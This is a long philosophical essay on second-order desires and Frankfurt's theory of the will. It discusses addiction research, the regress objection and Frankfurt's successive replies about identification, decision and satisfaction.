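# Second-order desires and whether people can change what they fundamentally value

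## What it means to want to want something

A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires, such as a wish to gain a new one or lose an existing one. Philosophers of action and moral psychologists use the idea to approach the older question of whether people can change what they fundamentally value or can only act on the values they already have.

A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires. Suppose an accountant does careful work but finds most of it dull. She wants to finish an audit, have a coffee and be home by six. These are first-order desires, because each is a desire to do something or for something to be so, and none is about her desires. She also wishes she enjoyed the work more. She opens the file in the morning because it is due on Friday, but she would like to open it because she wants to know what is in it. This wish is second-order because it is about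 a desire of her own, one she lacks or has only faintly.

The term "second-order desire" comes from Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), which made the idea the basis of a theory of persons and free will. Frankfurt deliberately uses "want" loosely. Someone can want a thing while feeling nothing at the thought of it, without knowing that she wants it, or even while sincerely believing that she doesn't. She can therefore have a second-order desire that she has never put into words. Second-order desires also aren't necessarily nobler than other desires. Frankfurt pointed out that people can form preferences among their own motives capriciously and from no moral point of view. Someone who wishes he minded less about other people's feelings, because minding slows his promotion, has a second-order desire too.

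In later lectures, Frankfurt (2005) connected these attitudes with the human habit of watching oneself. People notice what they feel, approve or disapprove of it, and may want to stay as they are or to be different. Frankfurt thought that dividing ourselves in this way damages our capacity for untroubled spontaneity. An accountant who is bored and wishes she weren't has a second problem in addition to her boredom.

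### Wanting, liking and judging good

The example contains a slip. The accountant wants to *enjoy* her work, and enjoying a thing is different from wanting it.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that to want something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. Liking something is taking pleasure in it, and judging it good is reaching a verdict that one could state and defend. In everyday life the three usually occur together, which has led philosophers to propose each of them as what desire really is. Someone who wants tea, for example, puts the kettle on, enjoys the thought of tea, and thinks tea is a good idea.

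*The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reviews evidence from animal research that wanting and liking can separate. Researchers can gauge whether a rat likes a taste from its face, because rats lick their lips at sweet things and gape at bitter ones, much as human infants do. In one set of experiments, researchers destroyed 98 to 99 percent of the dopamine (a chemical messenger in the brain) in the regions that matter most for reward. The rats never again ate, drank or pursued any reward of their own accord, but they still showed the normal signs of liking a sweet solution when it was run into their mouths. When researchers instead stimulated the dopamine system, the animals pursued food harder but liked it no better.

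Robinson and Berridge think something similar happens in human addiction. Repeated drug use makes this system over-reactive in vulnerable people, so their wanting grows while their liking stays flat or falls, often alongside a sincere desire to quit. In one experiment they describe, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. The users said both buttons were worthless, but they still pressed the cocaine button more.

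There are two reasons to be cautious about applying this to the accountant. Robinson and Berridge put "wanting" in quotation marks because they mean a particular pull that cues trigger through the dopamine system, while philosophers mean something much broader. And a 2025 review, *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, treats cases where wanting diverges from reward as departures from a norm in which wanting goes along with how rewarding a thing is. Many of the known cases involve addiction or some other interference with dopamine. The evidence therefore establishes that wanting and reward can diverge, but leaves open how far they do so in ordinary working life.

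It matters whether the accountant wants more drive or more enjoyment. A bonus scheme might make her keener to get through audits without making them any more pleasant. Strictly, only her wish for more drive is a second-order desire, since enjoyment is not itself a desire. Her wish for more enjoyment is closely related, and most people who have one of these wishes probably have the other as well.

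A person can also want something without judging it good. Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, describes a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. The player sees no good in doing this, not even a small good that other considerations outweigh.

It is less clear whether the separation works in the other direction. The accountant may believe that audits are worth doing, because pensioners lose their savings when nobody checks the books, yet say that she has no desire to do one. Watson would suspect her of exaggerating, because on his view anyone who thinks something good already wants it, though perhaps not strongly enough to act. The philosopher Dennis Stampe, whose position the encyclopedia entry summarises, distinguishes believing that a thing is good from its *seeming* good, and ties desire to the seeming. On his account she could be sincere,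 because she can believe that auditing is good without its seeming good to her.

### Valuing a thing for itself and valuing it as a means

To value something is, roughly, to treat it in thought and action over time as worth having or protecting. Philosophers disagree about the exact definition. Watson suggests that a person's values are the ends and principles she would, in a calm and honest moment, describe as making up a good and defensible life, so an urge to hit someone with a racquet would not count as a value.

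People value some things only as a means to something else. An accountant values her train pass because it gets her to the office, and if the office closed, she would no longer care about the pass. Her final values are the things she values for their own sake. A person can value the same thing in both ways. For example, a father wants his daughter to do well for her sake, but also because he sleeps badly when she is in trouble. A person's fundamental values are the most central of her final values, the ones that many of her other wants depend on.

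Philosophers often use "intrinsic" for what is here called "final" value. In *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value*, Zimmerman and Bradley (2025) give "in itself" and "for its own sake" as standard glosses on intrinsic value. But they discuss the value that things have, whereas the question about the accountant concerns what *she* values. She could value something for its own sake even if it had no worth.

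Behaviour alone does not show what a person's final values are. Watson observes that a man may want to eat because he is hungry, because he wants to be well nourished, or because eating is pleasant, and that his desire may have all three sources. Similarly, the accountant may turn up for work every morning because she values the salary, her colleagues, the work itself, or some mixture of these.

Second-order desires also divide into ends and means, and many are means. In the encyclopedia's example, a drunken reveller wakes a sleeper, who wants to yell but also wants not to act on that desire, because yelling could get a rock thrown through the window. This second-order desire is a means of protecting the window. The sleeper might also value being civil for its own sake. Holding back would then be an instance of civility rather than a means to it, and philosophers call the desire to hold back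 a "realizer" desire.

The accountant's wish could be of any of these kinds. Perhaps she wants to want her work because dull days feel long. Perhaps she values being wholehearted in whatever she does, and caring about audits would be part of that. Or she may want to be someone who cares about her work, with no further purpose. The encyclopedia leaves open how often anybody has a second-order desire of the last kind. This matters to whether people can change what they fundamentally value, because when a wish to change one's values serves a further end, that end is itself a value, and the person relies on it while trying to change the others.

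### Why a new means or a new belief is not a new value

How instrumental desires form is fairly uncontroversial. A person wants some end for its own sake, comes to believe that a certain step would make it more likely, and so wants to take that step. Other things being equal, a rational person wants the step more strongly the more she wants the end and the more useful she thinks the step is. Her instrumental desires can therefore change a great deal while her ends stay the same.

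People sometimes change how they pursue something they value without valuing it any less. For example, a man who visits his mother every Sunday may start telephoning her instead when she moves abroad, but he still values her company and her happiness as much as he did before.

A person's desires can change because a belief has changed, even though their final values have not. For example, a woman campaigns for rent control because she wants poor tenants to be better off, then campaigns against it after research persuades her that it reduces the supply of housing they can afford. She still wants the tenants to be better off, though her neighbours may say that her values have changed. A decent test is whether she would go back to her old position if the research turned out to be faulty. If restoring the old belief would restore the old desire, her final value never changed. If she had stopped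 caring about the tenants, correcting the research would not renew her support for rent control.

New beliefs may nevertheless *cause* a change in final values. The philosopher Michael Smith has argued that if someone believes she would want a thing were she rational, this belief tends to make her want it for its own sake. The encyclopedia entry leaves open whether this is right, because the new desire might only be a way of realizing a desire she already had, such as the desire to be rational, and the two kinds of desire are hard to tell apart by introspection.

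Means can also turn into ends with little or no reasoning. On one theory of learning that the entry describes, an infant first wants to be dry and fed. Its mother's presence regularly comes just before both, and the infant comes to want her presence for its own sake. If that account is right, the accountant who took the job for the money could come to love it for its own sake. The job's value to her would change from instrumental to final, though the distinction between the two would remain as sharp as ever.

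### Ownership, change and responsibility

People often confuse three questions about a person's desires: which of them are really hers, whether she can change her final values, and whether she is responsible for having them.

People sometimes disown their desires, as when they describe a craving as something that happens to them. Such a desire is still theirs in one sense, but philosophers use "identification" for whatever makes a desire a person's own in a stronger sense. Frankfurt proposed that second-order desires provide this ownership. Addiction is the usual example, but Joshua Knobe (2024) argues in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters* that it is misleading.

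When Sandra craves heroin and wishes she didn't, many people say that the craving is not part of her true self. In Knobe's reversed case, Sandra has an aversion to heroin and wishes she could lose it to fit in with her friends, but people still tend to count the aversion as part of her true self. In a third case, a student feels drawn to one subject but believes on reflection that she ought to study another, and most people identify her true self with the attraction she disapproves of. Knobe concludes that people base these judgments on which desire they themselves think is good, and that Sandra's own second-order desires have little to do with it. These findings are about how people ordinarily talk, and a philosopher could answer that ordinary talk is confused. But they make it risky to base a theory of which desires are a person's own on the addict's case alone.

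Whether someone can change her final values is largely a question of fact, and it is distinct from whether those values can change. A new father may find that his ambitions have shrunk and that his child matters more to him than anything else. His final values have changed, but it doesn't follow that he changed them or could have done so by trying.

Responsibility is a separate question. T. M. Scanlon, rereading twenty-five years of Frankfurt's articles, noticed that their emphasis shifted from ownership of one's desires, as a precondition of moral appraisal, to an ideal of psychic health. Someone could meet that ideal and have no inner conflict, yet still have values for which other people would want to hold her to account.

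Whether a desire is a person's own, whether they can give it up, and whether they are to blame for acquiring it are separate questions that can have different answers. A mother's love for her son is fully her own, even though she could not give it up if she tried. A man whose family taught him at the age of six to despise foreigners may now fully endorse his contempt. His endorsement does much to make the contempt his own, but it doesn't settle whether he could lose it or whether he is to blame for having acquired it.

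Ownership and responsibility each lead to an infinite regress, and the two look alike. The regress of endorsement concerns ownership. If a desire is the accountant's own only when a higher desire endorses it, that higher desire needs endorsing by a still higher one, without end. Each step moves to a higher level of the desires she has now, from wanting something to wanting to want it, and so on.

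The regress of self-creation is a problem about responsibility. If a person is responsible for her actions only when she has chosen the values behind them, she must also have chosen the values that guided that choice, and so on without end. Tracing these choices back through her life leads to infancy, when she had no values to choose with.

Philosophers also disagree about where final values come from, and the answer affects what it could mean to change them. On one view, people discover their values, as when the accountant realizes, perhaps late, what she cannot help caring about. On another, people choose them, as when she commits herself to something and has no earlier reasons for doing so. On a third, people learn them, as when she works at caring about auditing before she can properly see what there is to care about in it.

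## Frankfurt's account of the will a person wants to have

In his 1971 paper, Frankfurt reserves the word "will" for the desire that moves a person to act, or would move her if she acted. If an accountant wants to finish an audit, go for a walk and ring her sister, but only goes for a walk, her will is the desire to walk. A person's will is therefore one of her first-order desires, or several working together. It can differ from what she intends. If a man firmly intends to spend the evening on his tax return but watches television because his desire to watch it is stronger, his will is the desire to watch television.

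### The doctor who wants a craving

Some second-order desires are about which desire becomes a person's will, and Frankfurt uses the example of a doctor to distinguish these from other second-order desires. The doctor gives psychotherapy to narcotics addicts and thinks he would help them more if he knew what it was like to crave the drug, so he wants to have the craving. He wants a real craving, which would incline him to take the drug, and not just the sensations that go with it. But he doesn't want to take the drug, and he may prudently lock it away before the craving arrives. If someone gave him a dose today, it might not satisfy any desire he has.

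The doctor wants to have a desire without wanting it to become his will. Frankfurt contrasts him with a man who wants the desire to concentrate on his work to be the one that moves him. This man has a second-order volition, which is a desire that a certain first-order desire be one's will.

Frankfurt points out that the doctor can want to want the drug without having any desire for it, but that the other man logically can't want to be moved by his desire to concentrate unless he already has that desire. This makes the accountant, who wishes she opened her files out of curiosity, hard to classify. If she is faintly curious, and wants her curiosity to count for more than the deadline, she has a second-order volition. If she isn't curious at all, she can't have one on Frankfurt's definitions, even though, unlike the doctor, she wants curiosity to move her once she has it.

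Many people who want to change their values are in her position, because they lack the desire they would like to act on. Frankfurt's theory mainly concerns which of a person's existing desires leads them to act. Someone could be excellent at acting on the desire they want to act on and still be unable to acquire a new one.

### Persons and wantons

Frankfurt thinks second-order volitions make a creature a person. He calls a creature a "wanton" if it has first-order desires but no second-order volitions. He believes that all nonhuman animals and very young children are wantons. His definition of a person does not depend on species, so members of another species could be persons and some human beings might not be.

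A wanton may reason well about how to get what he wants, and put off one desire for the sake of another, but he never considers whether he wants to be moved by the desires that move him. The philosopher P. S. Greenspan illustrates this with her cat, Rambo. When she calls, he sometimes comes, sometimes only moves his eyes and tail, and sometimes ignores her. He may have reasons, such as wanting to be petted or to avoid having his claws clipped, but he has no view about which of these desires should move him.

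Frankfurt admits that his boundary is somewhat arbitrary. A creature with second-order desires like the doctor's but no second-order volitions would count as a wanton, though it would differ greatly from a cat. Adults can also be wanton about some things and not others. Few people care which desire moves them to choose tea over coffee, but many care whether they visit a sick friend out of affection or guilt.

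### Freedom of action and freedom of the will

Freedom of action is, roughly, the freedom to do what one wants to do. Frankfurt defines freedom of the will by analogy, as the freedom to have the will one wants. A creature can have either freedom without the other. A dog off its lead is free to run wherever it likes, but it has no free will because it has no preference about its will. A man secretly locked in a room is not free to leave, but he can still decide as freely as before whether to leave.

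*Sanctification, Hardening of the Heart, and Frankfurt's Concept of Free Will* (Stump, 1988) sets out the conditions more exactly, after corrections from Frankfurt. A person has freedom of the will if she has second-order volitions, if her will does not conflict with them, and if she has the will she has *because* of them, so that with different second-order volitions she would have had a different will. Under the last condition, someone whose will matches the will she wants only by luck does not yet have free will. But she need not struggle to have it. Frankfurt observes that some people who want to be kind are kind without effort, while others find themselves moved by nastiness.

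Frankfurt thinks a theory of free will should explain why people want it and why they don't credit animals with it. He uses both tests against the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, who held that a free agent starts a chain of physical causes without being caused to. Frankfurt replies that a rabbit moving its leg might do this too, and that nobody has a reason to care whether he moves his hand in this way, since it would feel no different. Frankfurt's own theory easily explains why people value free will, since having it satisfies their second-order desires and lacking it frustrates them.

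Frankfurt also thinks his theory is neutral about determinism, the view that earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. A woman might be able to govern her temper because of a patient upbringing or by chance, and the ability would be equally real either way. Watson (1982), in *Free Will*, adds that we can tell a kleptomaniac from an ordinary thief, or a person from a wanton, without finding a break in the chain of causes.

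This neutrality depends on what "could" means. Frankfurt says that someone with a free will could have had a different will, and he concedes that philosophers disagree about how to understand this. If it means only that the person's will would have been different had her second-order volitions been different, it is compatible with determinism. An opponent will answer that she must also have been able to have different second-order volitions. Stump notes that people who think determinism rules out free will can accept Frankfurt's account too. They would add that nobody in a deterministic world meets its conditions.

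### The unwilling, wanton and willing addicts

Frankfurt applies these ideas to three imaginary drug addicts who have the same physiological condition and the same irresistible craving, and who differ only in their attitudes to it.

The unwilling addict wants to take the drug and also wants to refrain. His second-order volition is for the desire to refrain to be his will, and he tries everything he can think of to resist the craving. He always fails, so his will is to take the drug, and it is not free because it isn't the will he wants. Frankfurt argues that by siding with the desire to refrain, the addict makes it more truly his own and dissociates himself from the craving. The addict can therefore meaningfully say that the force moving him is not his own and that he doesn't take the drug of his own free will.

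Greenspan uses "free action" more broadly. She says that when she gave in during her own failed attempts to stop smoking, she acted freely, because she did what she immediately wanted to do, but without free will. This description fits Frankfurt's addict, who could not have held out at all, less well than it fits a smoker who could have held out a little longer.

The wanton addict may have the same two conflicting first-order desires, but he has no second-order volition about them. Whichever desire is stronger becomes his will. He will be partly dissatisfied either way, since he can't both take the drug and refrain, but he doesn't care which desire moves him to act. Frankfurt says that he lacks free will "by default", because there is no will he wants to have. He may still act freely in the sense that the dog does, by doing what he wants with nothing in his way. But Frankfurt's fuller description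 of acting freely includes being moved by the desire one wants to be moved by, and the wanton addict never meets that condition.

The willing addict is delighted with his addiction. He wants the drug, and he has a second-order volition that this desire should be his will. If the craving faded, he would try to revive it. He has the will he wants, but Frankfurt says it is not free, because the craving would move him whether or not he wanted it to. He does not meet Stump's requirement that his will would have been different if his second-order volition had been different.

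According to Frankfurt, the willing addict takes the drug freely even though his will is not free, and he may be morally responsible for taking it. A person acts freely when he does what he wants because he wants to, and the desire that moves him is the one he wants to be moved by. To have a free will, he must also be able to make a different desire his will. Frankfurt thinks responsibility requires only acting freely. The willing addict would have taken the drug even if he had been able to refrain, so he can hardly complain that the craving forced itself on him.

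Frankfurt says only that he is "inclined" to think the willing addict's desire has two sufficient causes, his physiology and his wish to be moved by that desire. It isn't obvious that the wish has any effect. He would revive the craving if it faded, which shows that the wish *could* sustain his drug use, but while the craving is at full strength, his physiology may be the only cause. Greenspan recalls a clearer example from one of Frankfurt's later essays, in which a man who doesn't know he is addicted takes a drug simply because he likes its effects. His addiction would have made him take it anyway, but it plays no part in why he does. It is easier to hold this man responsible, because only his own reasons moved him.

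Few real people are as contented as the willing addict. In *What Would You Do Alone in a Cage with Nothing but Cocaine*, the philosopher Hanna Pickard (2026) describes people who come close in one respect, because they value their identity as addicts. Drug use organizes their days and gives them most of their friends, and they can't imagine who they would be without it. Pickard thinks this helps explain why some of them keep using drugs despite great harm to themselves.

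Pickard's evidence comes mostly from people who are quitting. In an informal study by the psychologist Robert West, half of the long-term smokers who had quit that week called themselves ex-smokers. Six months later, half of these were still not smoking, while everyone who had still called themselves a smoker had relapsed. The ex-smokers may have been less dependent to begin with, so the study doesn't show that the identity made the difference. Pickard reports, though, that larger studies also link non-addict identities with continued abstinence. Valuing an addict identity also falls short of what Frankfurt describes, because someone can value the company of other users and still hate the craving.

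### Whether craving is irresistible

Frankfurt was entitled to stipulate an irresistible craving in a thought experiment, but whether real addicts have one is a factual question. In *Craving for drugs*, Pickard (2024) lists Frankfurt among the philosophers who have championed the idea of irresistible craving, and argues that they are wrong.

Some of the best evidence comes from trials of contingency management, a treatment that rewards people for staying off a drug. Participants typically give urine samples and earn a voucher, a gift card or a chance to win a prize when a sample shows no trace of the drug. *Treatment of stimulant use disorder* (2020), a review of earlier reviews, found consistently positive results when the drug was a stimulant such as cocaine.

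*Contingency Management for Patients Receiving Medication for Opioid Use Disorder* (2021) covers people already taking medication for opioid addiction, usually methadone. Rewarding these patients for staying off stimulants significantly increased abstinence at the end of treatment in 18 of 22 studies. The programmes lasted 17.2 weeks on average, and the most a patient could earn averaged $14.51 a day. In the 18 studies with enough data to pool, rewarded patients did better than controls by 0.70 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.49 to 0.92), which puts the average rewarded patient ahead of about three-quarters of the control group.

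Results varied considerably across the pooled studies, and other meta-analyses have found smaller effects. *Use of a sequential multiple assignment randomized trial to test contingency management* (2023) cites a figure of 0.42 for abstinence from drugs in general. It also cites weaker effects in longer programmes, which may mean the benefit fades. But *Targeting Addiction Treatment Engagement* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which patients were more likely to be abstinent a year after contingency management than after other treatments.

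The trials are strong evidence that many addicts can abstain when they have something to gain, because fifteen dollars a day should make no difference if nothing could compete with a craving. They are weaker evidence about what happens at the height of a craving, because a urine sample doesn't show what the person felt. Some patients may have stayed away from the places where they used to buy drugs, and so had fewer cravings to resist. The results are also averages, so the rewards may not have helped some patients.

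*Addiction and the Brain-Disease Fallacy* (2014) recounts a court case in which a drinker showed control over his drinking. A court in Austin, Texas, convicted Leroy Powell of public intoxication in 1966. He appealed on the ground that he was a chronic alcoholic, and a psychiatrist testified that he was powerless not to drink. Powell then told the court that he had taken one drink at eight that morning and stopped because he knew he had to appear at his trial.

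Experiments on rats once seemed to support the opposite view, but those rats lived alone in bare cages. When researchers gave them unlimited cocaine, 90 percent pressed the lever repeatedly, neglected food and water, and died within three weeks. As Pickard recounts, Serge Ahmed gave rats with a long history of drug use a second lever that delivered sweet water, and 90 percent chose the water, even when the drug dose was high and the water required more presses. Marco Venniro and colleagues offered the company of another rat instead, and almost every rat chose company, unless it came with a painful shock or a long delay. However, a rat is a wanton in Frankfurt's sense and can't try to resist its own craving, so we learn more from these experiments about the wanton addict than about the unwilling one.

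Pickard also argues that *no* desire could be irresistible. She imagines an alcoholic about to drink what he thinks is vodka when a friend convinces him that the glass contains poison. He still craves vodka, but he doesn't drink. If the glass holds nine parts vodka to one part poison, enough to make him ill, only some alcoholics will drink, and with enough poison nobody will. In her view, a desire explains an action only together with a belief, so a change of belief can always change what the person does.

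The glass of pure poison proves little, since an alcoholic who refuses it isn't resisting his craving for vodka. The mixed glass is a better test because drinking it would satisfy the craving. But a defender of Frankfurt could accept that everyone would refuse a sufficiently poisonous glass and still doubt that the alcoholic can refuse an ordinary glass of vodka. The unwilling addict needs to be able to refrain in his actual circumstances, and Pickard's example changes them by adding poison.

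Robinson and Berridge, who separate "wanting" from liking, take a middle position. They cite a ten-year study that found this separation in drinkers who developed alcohol use disorder. They also report that up to 45 percent of people with Parkinson's disease who take drugs that directly stimulate dopamine receptors may develop strong new urges, which sometimes lead to compulsive gambling, shopping or binge eating.

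Robinson and Berridge accept that addicts can resist such desires, respond to rewards and threats, and often choose when to take drugs. They propose that addiction can involve a "motivational compulsion", which a person may resist many times but is unlikely to resist every time. They compare addicts to starving people, who think constantly about food and find it nearly impossible to leave alone.

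Robinson and Berridge disagree with Pickard about how unusual addicts' desires for drugs are. Robinson and Berridge think that most people never face temptation this intense. Pickard cites a study in which cocaine users rated food and sex as more desirable in general than drugs, and a brain-imaging study in which addicts' responses to drug cues looked just like healthy people's responses to food. But the cocaine users reversed their ratings when they imagined being under the influence. And if "wanting" can be unconscious, as Robinson and Berridge believe, people may underestimate how much they want a drug when asked.

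Relapse doesn't require an irresistible desire. Pickard adopts an explanation by the philosopher Chandra Sripada, who thinks self-control depends on attention, monitoring and reasoning, each of which sometimes fails by chance. Suppose a woman has ten cravings a day and a 99 percent chance of resisting each one. If the chances are independent, her probability of getting through thirty days without a lapse is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. She would almost certainly lapse within the month, even though she could resist any particular craving.

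### What remains if addicts can resist

Frankfurt's distinctions between desires, volitions and the will apply even when a craving can be resisted. The woman who resists 99 cravings and gives in to the next one still acts on a desire she did not want to be her will. *Addiction and autonomy* (2023) uses the term "mismatch theories" for accounts that locate the addict's loss of autonomy in this kind of gap between the will she has and the will she wants.

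Frankfurt's verdict on the unwilling addict is less secure. He infers that this man's will isn't free because it isn't the will he wants. But Frankfurt defines freedom of the will as an ability, and people don't always use their abilities. If the craving is resistible, the unwilling addict may be able to have the will he wants but fail to use that ability. He may also have the ability in some circumstances and lack it in others. Powell, for example, perhaps had it on the morning of his trial but not on an ordinary night.

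The example of the willing addict changes more, because Frankfurt called this man's will unfree on the grounds that the craving would have moved him whatever he wanted. If the addict could have resisted the craving had he wanted to, his will may be free, and he is no longer an example of responsibility without free will. Frankfurt could reply that he needs only an imaginary case, since one possible counterexample is enough to refute a general rule. But if Pickard is right that no desire could be irresistible, then even in the imaginary case something other than a desire would have to guarantee that the man takes the drug.

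The wanton addict lacks free will however strong or weak his craving is, because he has no preference about his will. He may still be responsible for what he does. Greenspan argues that an adult who has never thought about her smoking is responsible for it in a way that a cat could not be, because she has a general capacity to reflect on and control her desires but has not applied it to smoking.

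Some people defend the idea of irresistible craving because they fear that addicts will otherwise be blamed for their condition. In *Responsibility without Blame for Addiction*, Pickard (2017) thinks that this confuses responsibility with blame. She worked in a therapeutic community for people with personality disorders, many of whom were also addicted to drugs. The staff held members responsible for using drugs and harming themselves, because members had to act differently to recover and would try only if they believed they could. But the staff aimed to do this with compassion and without blame.

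## The regress objection and Frankfurt's replies

Frankfurt's unwilling addict sides with his desire to refrain from the drug by forming a second-order volition, but that volition is itself a desire. He regards his craving as something that merely happens in him, and he could wonder whether the same is true of his wish to be free of it. If he needs a third-order desire to settle the question, he can wonder about that one too.

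### The argument

Critics turn this thought into an argument against any theory on which a desire is a person's own because a higher desire endorses it. The argument has three premises:

1. A desire is a person's own only if she has a higher desire that endorses it.
2. A higher desire can make a lower one her own only if the higher desire is also her own.
3. Nobody has an endless series of higher and higher desires.

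Together these premises imply that nobody has any desires of her own. Suppose a woman has a first-order desire D₁. If D₁ is her own, she must have a second-order desire D₂ that endorses it, and D₂ must also be her own. That requires a D₃, which requires a D₄, and so on. By the third premise the series stops somewhere, say at D₅. No higher desire endorses D₅, so it isn't her own and can't make D₄ her own. D₄ then can't make D₃ her own, and by the same reasoning neither D₂ nor D₁ is her own.

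A defender could give up the second premise and say that D₂ can make D₁ the agent's own without being her own itself. The series then stops at a desire that she doesn't own, and it is hard to see how such a desire could make the ones below it hers. If a hypnotist had planted D₂ in her, few people would say that it made D₁ more truly hers.

The argument applies to Frankfurt's man who wants his desire to concentrate on his work to be the one that moves him. In Frankfurt's theory, this volition makes the desire his own. But suppose he has the volition because his father despised idle people and said so for years. He may ask whether he wants to be moved in this way or has only absorbed what his father wanted. A third-order desire in favour of the volition wouldn't reassure him, since his father's influence could explain that too. And if he has no third-order desire, because the question has never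 occurred to him, nothing in the theory so far makes the volition his.

Frankfurt acknowledged in 1971 that the series of higher-order desires has no theoretical limit. He thought that only common sense and "a saving fatigue" keep people from refusing to identify with any desire until they have formed one of the next order up. He called the endless forming of such desires "humanization run wild" and thought it would tend to destroy a person. He also noted that second-order desires can conflict. Someone who can't resolve such a conflict may have no second-order volition, and Frankfurt expected that either he would be unable to act or his will would operate without his participation.

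### Three problems in one

*Autonomy beyond Voluntarism* (2000) distinguishes several difficulties that critics often conflate. Three matter here: the endless ascent to higher-order desires, the unendorsed starting point, and the authority of higher-order desires.

The infinite regress may be the least serious problem. A person can't perform infinitely many acts of endorsement, but she might be disposed to endorse each desire if asked, much as someone who can count is disposed to give the next number after any number.

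Even an endless series of higher-order desires might not explain what first makes a desire the person's own. If everyone in a queue promises to pay the person in front once the person behind has paid them, making the queue infinitely long doesn't add any money. Similarly, if desires become a person's own through endorsement by higher desires, at least one desire in the series must be the person's own for some other reason.

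The problem of authority would remain even if there were only two orders of desire and the person undoubtedly owned both. We would still need to explain why the higher desire expresses what she stands for when the two conflict. Knobe's Sandra wishes she could lose her aversion to heroin, but most people would not take this second-order desire to express what she stands for.

In 1975, Watson questioned the authority of second-order desires by asking whether someone could be as indifferent about them as Frankfurt's wanton is about his first-order desires. The man at his desk might want to be moved by his desire to concentrate and also by his desire to go home to his children, and not care which of these second-order desires wins. Watson argued that the second-order desires would then only increase "the number of contenders", from two conflicting desires to four.

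In his later introduction to *Free Will*, Watson added that Frankfurt has the explanation backwards. Frankfurt wanted to explain identification through higher-order desires, but Watson argued that a higher-order desire has no special authority unless the person already identifies with it.

According to Chen (2024) in *Frankfurt's concept of identification*, Frankfurt can accept the regress, cut it off arbitrarily, or admit that a hierarchy of desires is only part of the explanation and supply the rest. Over two decades, he tried three ways of supplying the rest.

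### A commitment that "resounds"

Frankfurt gave his first reply in the 1971 paper, before Watson published the objection. Frankfurt wrote that when someone identifies "decisively" with a first-order desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders. For example, a person who wants, without reservation or conflict, to be moved by his desire to concentrate can insist that no question about a third-order desire arises. He may never have considered whether he wants his second-order volition, but he isn't indifferent to it as a wanton would be, because in committing himself he has already decided that there is nothing further to ask.

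Frankfurt thought it relatively unimportant whether we say that the commitment implicitly generates an endless series of confirming desires or that it makes questions about higher orders of desire pointless. The choice matters more than he allowed. If the commitment generates the confirming desires, they give it no further support, since they exist only because of it. His reply therefore depends on the second description, and he needs to explain why the commitment makes those questions pointless.

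Watson thought Frankfurt had not answered the regress objection. Deciding that no further questions remain may just mean refusing to consider them, which is arbitrary. A bigot, for example, can be decisive about his contempt for foreigners because he refuses to question it.

If decisive commitment is more than a refusal, Watson continued, then the commitment is what makes a desire someone's own, and the orders of desire are secondary. People can commit themselves to courses of action as well as to desires. The man could commit himself to finishing his report this afternoon without first reviewing his desires and choosing one to be moved by. Watson thought that in practical thinking people usually ask what is most worth doing, often about options they had no desire for until then, and that their second-order volitions follow from the answer.

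### Deciding when to stop checking

In *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), Frankfurt conceded that his talk of decisive commitment had been "terribly obscure". Rostbøll writes in *Freedom as Satisfaction?* (2004) that Frankfurt also conceded that being of a higher order isn't enough to give a desire authority. Frankfurt still thought a person could end the series of higher-order desires without being arbitrary, and defended this by comparing identification with arithmetic.

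Suppose an accountant adds up a column of invoices twice, the second time from the bottom, and gets £4,310 both times. She could keep checking indefinitely, since arithmetic has no rule for when to stop. But if the results agree and she has no reason to expect a different one, she accepts the total because she believes that no further accurate check would require her to change her mind, and not merely because she refuses to go on. Frankfurt used this belief to explain what he had meant by a commitment that resounds. The accountant hasn't performed infinitely many checks, but she expects that any number of them would confirm her total.

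Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare offer a more modest reading, in which a person checking a sum may decide only that no more checking is warranted. She needn't judge that no conflict will ever turn up, and she may accept that she could later have reason to revise the total.

Frankfurt thought that a person can likewise reach a point where she has no reason to keep questioning her desires. She considers which desire she wants to be moved by, finds no conflict or doubt that would justify further questioning, and decides. Frankfurt pointed out that "decide" comes from a word for cutting off. By deciding, she makes the desire fully her own, and to that extent she "constitutes" herself.

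The decision resolves different conflicts in different ways. Someone who wants both to see a film and to play football can put the two in order and do one tomorrow. Frankfurt contrasts this with a man who wants to congratulate an acquaintance on a success but notices in himself a jealous desire to injure him. The man rejects the jealous desire altogether instead of postponing it, and in Frankfurt's phrase it is "extruded entirely as an outlaw". He may still feel it, but the conflict is now between him and a desire he has disowned rather than between two things he wants.

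The comparison with arithmetic is weakest on the point Frankfurt most needs it to support, that people can have grounds for confidence in endorsing a desire. Repeated checking gives the accountant grounds for confidence because the invoices have a correct total whatever she thinks. Frankfurt doesn't believe there is a correct answer of this kind about which desires to endorse. He allows that people can form second-order volitions capriciously or for no reason. Chen imagines someone who reflects on a desire, endorses it without doubt, and, when asked why, says he just feels like it. He has as little conflict as the accountant, but he has no grounds for his confidence.

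Frankfurt could answer that he only meant to show that *stopping* isn't arbitrary, and he seems to be right about that. If a man has no doubts about his endorsement of a desire, a demand that he keep examining it needs its own justification. But his reasons for stopping are not reasons for endorsing the desire in the first place, and without such reasons his endorsement has no authority.

A second difficulty is that a person may make a decision that isn't really hers. Rostbøll credits Michael Bratman with the point that people can make decisions unwittingly and without identifying with them. Peeters (2016), in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, adapts Frankfurt's jealous man to show how this could happen. A schoolboy envies a rival who got a better mark. The boy decides to side with his desire to congratulate the rival, and Peeters suspects that he does so to hide his envy from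 his classmates and himself. The boy sincerely believes he has decided what he wants to be moved by, but he made the decision out of wounded pride.

*Autonomy beyond Voluntarism* suggests how Frankfurt might respond. Deciding is always something a person does, so the act can't be passive, although the resulting decision may be self-deceptive or have no effect on how the person feels and behaves. But then the act of deciding loses its power to constitute the person. If the schoolboy's decision can misrepresent him, something else must determine whether the desire to congratulate his rival is his. And if he needs a further decision to make the first one his own, the regress begins again, with decisions in place of desires.

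### Satisfaction

In *The Faintest Passion* (1992), Frankfurt dropped the appeal to decisions. He held that a person identifies with a desire when she has a higher-order desire that endorses it and is *satisfied* with that higher-order desire. He defined satisfaction as a state of the whole psychic system that consists only in the absence of any tendency to change it. The person has no interest in making changes, but she needn't choose to leave things as they are or judge that they couldn't be better.

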